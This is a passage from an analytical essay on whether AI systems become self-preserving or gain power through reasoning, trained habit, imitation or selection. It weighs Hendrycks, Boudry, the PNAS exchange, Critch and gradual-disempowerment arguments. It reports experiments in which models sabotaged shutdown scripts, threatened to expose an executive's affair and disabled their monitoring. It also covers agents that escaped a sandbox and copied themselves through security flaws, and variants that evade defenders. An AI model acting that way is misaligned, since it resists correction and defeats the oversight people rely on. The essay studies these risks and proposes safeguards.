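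These differences don't follow capability in any simple way. The companies' leading models had broadly similar abilities at the time, yet some nearly always complied and one nearly always resisted. If capability alone produced a drive for self-preservation, they should have behaved more alike. Chin concludes that the behaviour depends on how each company trains its models and isn't inherent to language models.

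Two other studies that Chin describes put models under more pressure. Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in a simulated office, where some learned that an executive planned to shut them down. Several threatened to reveal the executive's affair. The researchers had deliberately closed off less harmful options, and said they had not seen such behaviour in real use. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail rarer but didn't eliminate it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that its developers were about to interfere. o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 percent of runs, compared with under 1 percent without the strong wording. Apollo was testing whether o1 could recognise such a strategy, not how often it would use one in ordinary use.

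### Reasoning, habit or imitation?

A model might block a shutdown script for at least three reasons. It may be reasoning instrumentally, predicting that it will solve fewer problems if it shuts down. It may be acting out of habit, because training on maths and programming rewarded it for getting past obstacles to the right answer. Palisade's researchers think such training may be part of the explanation. Or it may be imitating human text, which contains many people who fear death and computers that refuse to be turned off.

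Instrumental reasoning, habit and imitation can mix. A model might learn from human writing that a machine can't finish a job once it is switched off, and then use this knowledge to reason about its own case. But the three should change differently as models become more capable. Instrumental reasoning should get more effective with better planning. A habit should depend on what training rewarded, and imitation on what the model read and which character it has learned to play.

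The existing results don't single out one explanation. Chin reports that models in Palisade's tests resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. For a model whose only goal is to finish its current task, a permanent shutdown should differ little from a temporary one, unless the model expects to finish the task later. The result fits fairly well with models imitating stories, which usually treat death as final. It would also fit a goal that extends beyond the task.

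Anthropic's follow-up to the blackmail study supports the same conclusion. Training Claude on AI safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. What models read about AI evidently affects their behavior. But good examples might suppress blackmail whatever originally caused it, so this result doesn't show what the cause was.

Claude was also much more likely to blackmail someone when its reasoning treated the situation as real. One would expect the opposite if it had been acting out what it took to be a story. But models may behave well in tests because training rewarded them for it, so this result doesn't rule out habit as the explanation.

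Experiments could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Instrumental reasoning predicts | A trained habit predicts | Imitation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy will finish the task after the shutdown | Resistance stops | Resistance continues if the script still looks like an obstacle | Resistance continues if the scene still resembles a story |
| The threat takes an unfamiliar form that the model has to work out | The model works it out and responds | Little resistance | Little resistance |
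| Developers leave out training on tasks with automatic checks | Resistance falls only if the model plans less well | Resistance falls | Little change |
| Developers remove texts about machines resisting shutdown | Little change | Little change | Resistance falls |

The first row assumes that the model cares only about the task. If it resisted even though another copy would finish the work, it might be acting out of habit, or it might value its own survival for some other reason. Researchers would need the other rows to find out which. They could also look for a prediction about the task in the model's internal activity just before it acts. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses similar methods to look for information about goals. A model's own explanation is weaker evidence. Heylighen points out that language models may invent a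 plausible account of their reasoning after the fact, as people often do.

Anyone who can query a model can try the first two changes. The other two require training a new model, and outsiders can't afford to train the largest ones. They could train small models instead, but a small model may be unable to work out how a shutdown would affect its task. If it resisted shutdown only out of habit or imitation, we would learn little about why a more capable model resists.

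## Can selection make AI systems self-preserving without instrumental reasoning?

The rabies virus can't reason, learn habits or imitate anyone, yet it changes animals' behavior in ways that help it spread. An infected dog often becomes aggressive and passes on the virus in its saliva when it bites. Strains that left their hosts calm would have reached fewer new hosts. The virus doesn't anticipate any of this, and a muzzled dog goes through the same illness even though it can't bite anyone.

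An AI system could likewise have traits that keep it in use without trying to stay in use. Suppose a thousand firms each have an AI assistant, and a hundred of these assistants are hard to remove, perhaps because they store customer records in a format no other program can read. Every year, half of the firms with an ordinary assistant replace it, but only a tenth of the firms with a hard-to-remove one do. If one new assistant in ten is hard to remove, the share of hard-to-remove assistants rises from 10 to 30 percent in ten years and levels off at about 36 percent. If developers instead copy the assistants already in use, so that new ones are as likely to be hard to remove as existing ones, the share reaches 85 percent in ten years and keeps rising.

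Unequal survival is enough to make hard-to-remove assistants more common, even if none of them predicts that a firm might replace it. They displace the other kind only if new assistants inherit the trait. If a vendor chose the unreadable format to keep its customers, the vendor was reasoning instrumentally, even though the assistant wasn't.

OpenAI's model GPT-4o stayed in use because of its effect on people. The company withdrew it from ChatGPT in 2025 but restored it after many users protested, some of whom had grown attached to the way it talked. The protests would have worked equally well whether or not GPT-4o had any notion of being withdrawn.

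One restoration isn't evolution. Selection would produce a trend only if models differed in how attached people get to them, the attachment delayed their retirement, and later models inherited whatever caused it. A company that trains its next model on the conversations users rated highest might well pass the trait on. But it might instead make the next model less endearing so that users won't mind its retirement. Unlike the hosts of the rabies virus, AI companies can redesign what is being selected, and much of the debate about AI evolution is about how much difference that makes.

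### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it won't make enough. Spelled out, his argument has five premises:

1. There will be many AI systems, and they will differ from one another.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some systems will spread more than others because of their traits.
4. Competition will weaken people's control over which traits spread.
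5. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and relations between AI systems and people are no exception.

He concludes that the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

The first three premises are biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and they are easy to accept. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so they will adapt it in different ways. Developers reuse parameters, data and training methods, and Hendrycks points out that even imitating a rival's system creates enough resemblance. Buyers will choose some systems over others. Hendrycks adds that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years, and that AI generations could be very short.

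The fourth premise matters more. Hendrycks expects competing firms to check their AI systems carefully at first, then less and less as months pass without a mistake. He also thinks developers have already given up control for performance. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that people could read, but nobody can tell why a modern neural network does what it does just by reading it.

For the fifth premise, Hendrycks argues that none of the ways altruism evolves would protect people. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, who may return the favour, but very capable AI systems might need nothing that people could offer. Animals help their relatives because relatives share their genes, and an AI system's closest relatives are other AI systems. Cooperative groups can outcompete uncooperative ones, but a group of AI systems might do better without human members.

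Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a special sense, for behaviour that helps a thing spread, often at the expense of others, regardless of intent. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both. An AI system that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also applies the term to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AI, because this reduces human control.

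By that standard, a spreadsheet program that replaced bookkeepers was also selfish, so the conclusion is less alarming than it sounds. Hendrycks sometimes makes the stronger claim that such systems will have no motivation to cooperate with people, but premises about what spreads don't establish a claim about motives. Selection might produce selfish motives, as it did in lions, or it might produce systems more like the fluke, which spreads without them.

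Selection can favor AI systems whose effects keep them running, even if they don't reason about self-preservation. Hendrycks compares an AI system that is easy to switch off with one so tightly built into daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. People will switch off the first kind more often, so the second kind remains. But he also predicts that AI agents will protect themselves because they can't achieve their goals otherwise, which is instrumental convergence. His scenario combines both routes, so refuting one would not refute the whole.

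### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this, because the conditions are a minimum and a process that meets them can be more or less Darwinian. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully their members are copied and how far success depends on an individual's own features.

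In a typical Darwinian population, individuals inherit from one or two parents, change in small steps and survive or die without anyone choosing among them. AI companies borrow ideas from one another, sometimes replace a whole design at once and choose what to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider this deliberate choice the most important difference. Even if all the variation were random, an intelligent selector could determine the cumulative result.

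They therefore compare AI development to domestication, which biologists usually define by who controls reproduction. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and have often killed dogs that attacked people or prevented those dogs from breeding. Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs as much as for wolves, but many dog breeds became meek and obedient. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, since most of them choose their own mates.

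Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development fits the broad sense, which includes breeding, but then predicts the results of blind selection. In an appendix, he defends ignoring the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that the distinction has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but it greatly affects which traits one should expect, as the differences between wolves and spaniels show.

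This objection seems logically correct to me, but it does not refute Hendrycks's fourth premise. He can reply that competition will make human selection so careless that it is effectively blind.

Boudry and Friederich respond with the example of aviation, which became safer while airlines competed, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish them. But buyers can only select against problems they notice. Plane crashes are widely reported, while a firm may never learn that its AI assistant is harder to replace than it needed to be.

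Boudry and Friederich stress that control over reproduction doesn't guarantee safety either. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. Breeders also make mistakes when they don't understand what they are breeding. Potato varieties have often turned out poisonous, which Boudry and Friederich attribute to dormant genes becoming active again.

They also consider whether an AI system could subvert its own domestication by hiding its selfishness from the people who select it. They reply that a system that planned this would already be selfish, so the plan can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to explain it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no good reason to expect this.

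Weeds suggest how selection can produce concealment without planning. Barnyard grass grows in rice fields, where farmers pull up every plant they can tell apart from rice. After centuries of weeding, some barnyard grass looks so much like young rice that farmers miss it. AI developers have an advantage over these farmers, since they can retrain a model and examine its internal activity. But if they discard only the models they catch deceiving them, they may end up with models whose deception they can't detect, as in Harris's model.

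### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the paper in which Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder from ecosystem settings. Their breeder setting is much the same as Boudry and Friederich's domestication. They warn that AI is getting close to an ecosystem setting, whereas Hendrycks warns that market competition already amounts to one.

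They also warn that imperfect attempts to stop AI systems from copying themselves select for systems that can evade those attempts, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose someone releases 1,000 self-copying agents, and each makes 0.8 copies on average before defenders delete it. The population shrinks by a fifth each generation and dies out after producing about 4,000 new copies. If each new copy has a one in 10,000 chance of a change that lets it evade the defenders and spread, the chance that such a variant appears before the population dies out is about one in three.

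If the defenders work faster, so that each agent makes only 0.5 copies on average, the chance that a release produces an evasive variant falls to about one in ten, so imperfect control is still worth having. But with ten separate releases, the chance that at least one produces an evasive variant rises to 63 percent, which helps explain why the HUN-REN Centre calls for control that is "absolute and complete".

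Boudry replied in a PNAS commentary that AI is "domesticated, not feral". *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives a longer version of his argument. Müller and colleagues had presented the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem setting, but Boudry points out that people chose its coding benchmarks and that none of its agents reproduces on its own. He contrasts it with Tierra, a computer simulation in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and arms races evolve in Tierra without anyone scoring the programs, although people keep the simulation closed off from other computers.

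Boudry also answers the claim that selecting AI for intelligence will make it harder to control, unlike selecting cows for milk. People have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs have not become harder to control. This shows that one kind of cognitive ability can grow without any drive to escape. The chess example is less reassuring about models that developers select for finding security flaws or working alone for days, because those abilities would help a system escape if anything, including a criminal's instructions, led it to try.

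The hardest case for both sides is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, copy and change. Müller and colleagues think the result looks more like ecology than husbandry because so many people are copying and choosing. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then favour versions that hold users' attention, and a criminal may favour versions that evade filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners also produced the traditional crops and breeds without a central plan, and that having many breeders with different tastes should make it less likely that AI systems all become selfish.

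That reply works well for traits that only some users want, but less well for traits that help a system whatever its users want. A lawyer, a gamer and a criminal may all prefer a model that seems more useful than it is, because none of them can check everything it does. Boudry would still call this breeding, and the harm would come from human choices, but people would be spreading a trait that none of them chose. This is close to what Darwin called unconscious selection, which he described as a step between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

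In their July reply, Müller and colleagues objected that breeders can test only behaviour and may miss rare disasters. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 99 percent chance of missing the failure. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would need to test about three million tasks. If customers give the model ten million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

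Boudry answered that breeders have long worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years by how they looked and behaved, without knowing anything about genes. This is true, but a dog with a hidden bad temper endangers only the people near it, while every copy of a model has the same hidden fault. Dogs also don't recognise a temperament test and behave well because of it, as a model might.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think that deceptive AI systems could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to copy themselves with inherited variations. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive, since nothing is at stake for them. He adds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that deception probably lowers a model's fitness, because companies retrain models that they catch deceiving people. This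 retraining is some evidence of domestication, but it applies only to the deception that companies catch.

### Which conditions hold now?

Evolution in an ecosystem setting requires replication, heredity, variation and selection, all without people in control. Most of these already exist under human control:

| Condition | Under human control | Outside human control |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Yes, people copy models all the time | Isolated reports, but no known lasting population |
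| Heredity | Yes, copies keep the same parameters, and new models reuse old methods and data | It would hold for any agent that copied itself completely |
| Variation | Yes, people modify and merge models, and some agents rewrite their own instructions | Possible, if agents that rewrite themselves also copied themselves |
| Selection | Yes, by benchmarks, companies and customers | Hardly any yet, because it needs a population that lasts |

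Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions and by exploiting security flaws, though they say this is not yet a result of evolution. Copying alone would not start evolution, which also requires variation. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses multiply without varying, which makes them a marginal case of natural selection at best.

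Variation could come from agents that change themselves as they work. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its instructions, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. If such an agent copied itself together with its memory, the copy would inherit what the original had learned. But the four conditions have to hold in the same population for many generations, so a self-revising agent in one laboratory and a self-copying agent in another don't meet them.

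A reader commenting on Boudry's essay objected that the distinction between domesticated and feral AI had already broken down, because agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped a sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that people can lose control of running AI agents. It would be evidence of evolution only if the agents had left altered copies of themselves and some had survived the clean-up better than others.

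On present evidence, Boudry is right that AI is still in a breeder setting, but we can infer little from this about how long it will stay there. He thinks it plausible that self-replicating AI will at some point get loose, by accident or because someone releases it.

He doesn't expect that to end in catastrophe. Hackers and defenders have fought over computer viruses for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A reader of his earlier essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred, so escaped AI systems might also keep some of their docility. But they would keep it only as long as it didn't hinder their spread, and software might go through many generations in a few years.

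Escaped AI systems might also not evolve blindly for long. A Stuff article about the PNAS paper describes how a language model could predict what it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides it. A model that did this would be reasoning instrumentally. Boudry and Friederich likewise expect very intelligent AI systems to direct their own evolution. Selection without reasoning therefore most plausibly explains self-preservation in fairly simple systems, which spread or stay in use without planning to. Such systems can still be dangerous, as the rabies virus shows.

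### Limits on copying

Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing what gets selected so that deception and loss of control become a disadvantage. In their reply to Boudry, they defend acting early by citing the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because the possible damage includes the collapse of society, they want to base policy on the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

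Boudry objects that this principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology. Opposition to genetically modified Golden Rice, for example, left children blind from a lack of vitamin A. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and the disagreement about precaution matters little there because few customers need software that spreads on its own. It matters much more for central control over all copying, which would make open-weight models hard to publish and take away their benefits along with their risks.

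Rana and Singh want regulators to be able to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need such controls. Besides banning AI systems from deploying themselves unsupervised, they would require developers to:

- keep lineage records of a system's instructions, memories, tools and modifications
- sign each variant, so that they can later revoke it
- keep independent logs of risky actions
- run shutdown tests, fixed in advance, under unfamiliar conditions.

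They call for measurable thresholds, but most of these are rules that a developer either follows or breaks. Regulators could measure the average number of working copies an agent makes in a sealed test network before defenders remove it. If the average is below 1, the population shrinks, but a variant with a higher average may still appear, as the example of the 1,000 agents shows.

Lineage records would also help detect selection for self-preservation in systems that never copy themselves. A company could give every generation of its models the same shutdown tests, and record how long each model stayed in service and which later models descended from it. If models that interfered with shutdown, or that users were reluctant to give up, stayed in service longer and had more successors, selection would be favouring self-preservation even if no model reasoned about its own survival.

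## Can power shift to AI systems when none of them seeks it?

Companies go through selection too. Suppose 1,000 delivery firms each toss a coin to decide whether a manager or a computer program will set their prices. The program is better at it, so only 10 percent of the firms with a program go out of business each year, compared with 40 percent of the firms with a manager. After five years, about 295 firms with a program and 39 with a manager remain. Programs now set the prices at 88 percent of the surviving firms, even though no firm switched methods and nobody had to find out which was better.

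The economist Armen Alchian (1950) used this kind of reasoning in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* to explain how an industry can look as if its firms maximised profit although none of them knows how. A plan that earns $1 million on average but might lose $2 million isn't clearly better or worse than one that always earns $800,000, so "maximise profit" doesn't tell an owner which to choose. But firms that make losses disappear, so the survivors are those that made a profit, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

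In one of Alchian's examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be the next day. If someone moves the stations to another road, the traffic moves too, although no traveller has changed route.

Long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when its scores are level again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. An observer who met only those pairs might think the leaders had a talent for tossing coins.

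Alchian wrote that motivation and foresight, "while sufficient, are not necessary" (quoted in Athenarium's *Uncertainty and the guide to action*). He didn't claim that business people lack foresight. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists now credit his article with reviving their approach after it fell out of favour between the wars, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. Both views can be right, since a process without foresight may produce firms that behave much as if they had it.

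Closures alone can therefore move decisions from people to software. The pressure on a firm depends on its competitors, however. Alchian compares it to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs, so a firm can keep its manager as long as its competitors are no better. The pricing programs gain nothing for themselves, because the owners take the profits and can replace a program whenever they like.

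### Companies that trade with one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how owners might lose that ability. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because any of them can lead the way.

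His main story, the "production web", goes roughly like this:

1. Technology companies sell software that advises managers. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff.
2. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.
3. The most automated companies make deals faster than the others, and increasingly trade among themselves. They include mines, builders, power suppliers and factories whose robots can make almost anything.
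4. Together they can now operate without outside suppliers. One of them develops software that improves the management software, and within a few years most of their human workers have retired on generous terms.
5. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer follow the money. Since the companies sell good products very cheaply, nobody can prove in court that they harm consumers.
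6. People eventually realise that the companies are not working for human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, the companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich. All the versions end the same way because competitive pressure works as a control loop, in which somebody gains by replacing people wherever they slow production down.

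He makes a similar point about war. Two countries each threaten to destroy the other if their warning systems detect an attack. A false alarm can start a war whether a computer launches the weapons or an officer does so on the computer's advice. Better warning systems would help, but so would ending the threats.

Critch doesn't regard these processes as agents, and he thinks some of them are good. He also says the same disaster can be explained by the behaviour of many agents or by the competition between them, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. He recommends addressing both, by giving AI systems a strong preference for keeping people in charge and by reducing the competition.

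The fastest version of the story is a weaker example of power shifting to AI systems that don't seek it. In that version, automated organisations plant news stories to influence companies, give homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation, and send armed drones to encourage heads of state to cooperate. Agents that do this are seeking power, even if they want it only for the sake of production. The slow versions are closer to a shift that no AI system aims at, though they too end with factories that somebody or something has defended against people.

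### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends Critch's argument about production to culture and the state. It starts from the observation that large institutions serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because the institutions need people's work, money and cooperation. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

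Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the United States, and workers have received around 60 percent of national income for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages stop providing that money. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which wages first rise, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore not disprove the theory. But workers' share of income has been stable in the data they cite, so they are forecasting a decline rather than describing one that has already happened.

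People might keep a comfortable income from shares or government payments and still lose influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and electricity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the absolute form as a chain of events from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who can't meet their basic needs. It classifies the risk as unintentional and places most of the remedies late in the chain, in how society adopts AI and supports people. Job loss leaves people unable to meet their needs only if they have no income besides wages, so taxes and benefits could prevent that outcome as long as governments still wanted to pay.

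Whether governments would want to act depends on what they need from their citizens. Suppose a government collects 900 of every 1,000 dollars of its revenue from workers. A general strike that halves those payments costs the government 450 dollars. If AI companies pay the 900 dollars and workers pay 100, the same strike costs it 50. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens. Automated police and armies would remove another check on governments, since human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

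In their account, culture evolves as people pass ideas on. Harmful ideas can spread this way too, but an idea that ruined every community that adopted it used to disappear along with its believers. If AI systems can also create and spread ideas, an idea could do more damage to people and still survive. An early, mostly harmless case is "Sydney", a moody personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney didn't need to want to spread for this to happen. But AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour, so the case also shows people controlling which patterns survive.

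The three institutions can correct one another, since a government can tax AI companies and voters can replace a government. But companies can also influence governments and voters, as tobacco companies did when they used their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy in one institution can create a weakness in another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, citizens depend on the state while the state no longer depends on their taxes. If it restricts harmful AI-made media, it gains power over what citizens can read.

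Power can shift to AI systems even if none of them plans anything. A minister automates an office to save money, a company lobbies against a rule that would reduce its profits, and a lonely person prefers an AI companion. Each choice may be sensible, but together they can leave people with less influence.

### What the accounts take for granted

Alchian's argument needs only firms that differ and a market that removes those with losses. The two arguments about AI need much more:

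| | AI capability | Competition | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alchian | None | Firms that keep losing money close | Nobody changes what firms need to survive |
| Critch | AI can run entire companies, including factories and mines | Slower companies lose ground quickly in almost every industry | Companies and governments fail to agree on limits |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI gradually becomes better or cheaper than people at nearly all work, without any sudden jump | Firms and states that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't | People can't agree on limits, or the limits fail, partly because people are losing influence |

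A reader who reviewed Critch's post favourably still doubted his assumption about competition, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. Alchian's race supports this doubt. If a country has only three banks and all of them employ human advisers, none has to dismiss its advisers until a faster bank opens. Competition between countries might eventually remove this protection, but the stories don't establish how soon.

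### An obedient company would still serve its owners

Several AI safety researchers who commented on Critch's post, including Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, thought that an ordinary alignment failure explained the outcome of his story. An AI-run company that served its owners would also automate everything, join the network of fast traders and produce as much as it could. But when its owners ran short of drinking water, it would use its wealth to get them some, which the production web's companies don't do. Critch's description of their objectives mentions large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices, which suggests that the companies pursue something other than what their owners want.

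Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A board that meets with its automated chief executive every week will slow the company down, so it switches to monthly meetings, then yearly ones. If each concession makes the company's decisions match the owners' wishes 1 percent less well, the match falls to 37 percent of its original level after 100 concessions. Every board would like the others to stop making these concessions, but doesn't want to be the only one that stops.

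The critics answered that a system is a standard example of misaligned AI if it keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they want. They seem right, because an obedient chief executive would warn the board where the concessions were leading and would still follow an order to change course.

The critics also thought that looking after people would slow a company's growth very little. Suppose one company reinvests 95 percent of its profits and pays its owners the rest, while its rivals reinvest 99 percent, and each company's growth rate is proportional to the share it reinvests. By the time the rivals have grown to 10,000 times their starting size, the company has grown to about 6,900 times its own, and it is still rich enough to feed its owners. Critch was more worried about the early years, when even a small lead for the company that cares least about people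 might make others copy it. Settling this would require an estimate of that lead, which the story doesn't give.

AI systems that obey their owners can still cause harm. Suppose 100 companies draw water from the same underground source. Each company that pumps more earns its owners $10 million but does $20 million of damage, which all 100 groups of owners share equally. Each group gains $9.8 million from its own company's extra pumping, so it tells its AI to pump more. When all 100 groups do this, each earns $10 million and loses $20 million, even though every AI system did what its owners asked. The owners lose money because they can't agree on a limit, and companies with human managers have the same problem.

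Making AI obedient also doesn't determine who gives the orders. Someone who owns no shares and has lost their job can't command any of these companies, however faithfully the companies serve their owners. This strongly supports the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough to preserve the influence of people in general. Their conclusion that *all* people, including shareholders and ministers, will lose power requires more assumptions.

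A critic can say that powerful people who want to keep their power would ask an obedient AI whether a reform would leave them powerless, and reject the reform if it would. One reply is that powerful people are already less free than they look. A chief executive who refuses to do what the company needs in order to compete may soon be replaced. But the replacement is also a person, chosen by other people, so competition among people who want to keep power explains why particular individuals lose it better than it explains why all of them would.

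### Would people notice and stop it?

Most people would oppose a process that threatened to starve them. At first, only a few companies and governments might have the most advanced AI, which would make an agreement easier to negotiate. They would also want to survive, and states with nuclear weapons have so far avoided nuclear war for a similar reason.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out this kind of resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but neglect feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, political movements and social conflict. He also stresses that people respond to what they expect. A healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may change the law or revolt long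 before it could take them. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a "social singularity", in contrast to the technological singularity that writers on AI usually discuss.

This is a good reason to distrust any forecast in which society moves in one direction without resistance. It doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička says he uses historical comparisons mainly to illustrate recurring patterns. The criticism is also a little too sweeping, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss limits on what AI may decide or own, taxes on AI revenue and new forms of democracy. They doubt that limits would last, because a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't.

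If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions serve people, the timing of resistance matters. Workers can win a strike while companies need them, and citizens can put pressure on the state by refusing to pay taxes while it depends on that money. Jedlička's point that people act on expectations is then more encouraging, since a movement that starts early still has this leverage. But people may see little reason to join such a movement while wages are rising, as they do at first in Kulveit and colleagues' model, or while goods are very cheap, as they are in Critch's story.

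Better measurements could warn people earlier that power is shifting to AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of the economy that AI produces, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. But a larger share of decisions made by AI may not mean that people have less control. They may have more control over a company where AI makes 60 percent of the decisions and directors can easily reverse any of them than over one where AI makes 20 percent and nobody can understand those decisions.

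### Who made the decision?

Explaining a change by "competitive pressure" or "evolution" can make it sound as if nobody chose it. In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), Joanna Bryson objects to the phrase "human-AI co-evolution" for this reason. She thinks that engineering AI systems gives people a kind of responsibility that real evolution doesn't. She would say the same even of AI's effects on human genes, because people are aware of what they are doing. She also asks readers to look at how the British and American governments have treated their own capacity to govern, and how far AI has enabled this.

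Her objection applies to the language of selection. "Competition automated the loans department" leaves out the directors who voted for it, the supplier who sold the software and the legislators who allowed it. All of them could have acted differently, and some profited.

Critch can accept this, since he says that explanations in terms of agents are compatible with explanations in terms of processes. Explaining why directors keep making the same choice doesn't excuse them, and it can also show who else is responsible. If any board that refused to automate would lose its customers, the legislators who could set one rule for the whole industry are partly responsible.

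One test of how much the process explains is whether different people in charge would have made the same decision. If ten different boards facing the same market would all automate within two years, replacing the directors will change little, and the rules of the market matter more. If four of the ten would find a profitable way to keep their staff, the other six had a real choice. Writers who say that competition leaves no choice should have to show that all the boards would automate.

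### A lender that must automate

A hypothetical lender makes 10,000 loans a year, earns $500 on each and has fixed costs of $2 million, so its annual profit is $3 million. Its loan officers take three days to answer an application. When rivals introduce AI systems that answer in a minute, the lender loses a fifth of its remaining customers every year. After four years it barely breaks even, and a year later it loses about $360,000, so the board decides to automate.

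Suppose first that every AI system in the lending industry obeys its owners. The loan officers lose their jobs, so they can no longer make an exception for an honest applicant with an odd record. The directors read perhaps 100 of the year's 10,000 decisions. If all the lenders tell their systems to avoid borrowers who are hard to assess, a self-employed carpenter with handwritten accounts may be refused everywhere. AI systems now make nearly all the decisions, and the carpenter has no one to persuade. But no system has tried to gain anything, and the owners can still change the policy or switch the systems off.

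An AI system can also fail to obey without seeking power. It may have learned to approve people who resemble past customers, and keep doing so after the board tells it to consider new kinds of customers. The board has then lost some control because of a fault in the system. It can replace the system once it notices the fault, and the system will not resist.

Other outcomes need more than a fault:

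| Outcome | Can it happen if every AI obeys its owner? | Does it require an AI that seeks power? |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers lose their say | Yes | No |
| Directors stop checking most decisions | Yes | No |
| Some applicants have nobody to appeal to | Yes | No |
| The system ignores a new lending policy | No | No, a fault is enough |
| The system lobbies against a law requiring human review | Yes, if the owners tell it to | Only if nobody told it to |
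| The system finds new ways to stay in charge whenever the directors try to replace it | No, unless the owners ordered it to resist them | Yes, if it does so without such an order |

The table leaves out the outcome that Critch and Kulveit and colleagues fear most, everyone permanently losing control, because it depends on what the owners ask for. Suppose one lender's board tells its AI to win as many customers as possible by the end of the year. A second lender's board gives the same instruction but requires that the board be able to overrule any decision. If that condition slows the second lender down, the first may outcompete it, and the first lender's directors will no longer decide anything, even though their AI did exactly what they asked.

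The first board could avoid this by ordering the system to hand back control at the end of the year, and an obedient system would comply. The board might still hesitate to give that order, since with human review it would again lose a fifth of its customers every year. A law requiring human review at every lender would remove this disadvantage against domestic lenders, but not against foreign ones that can serve the same customers.
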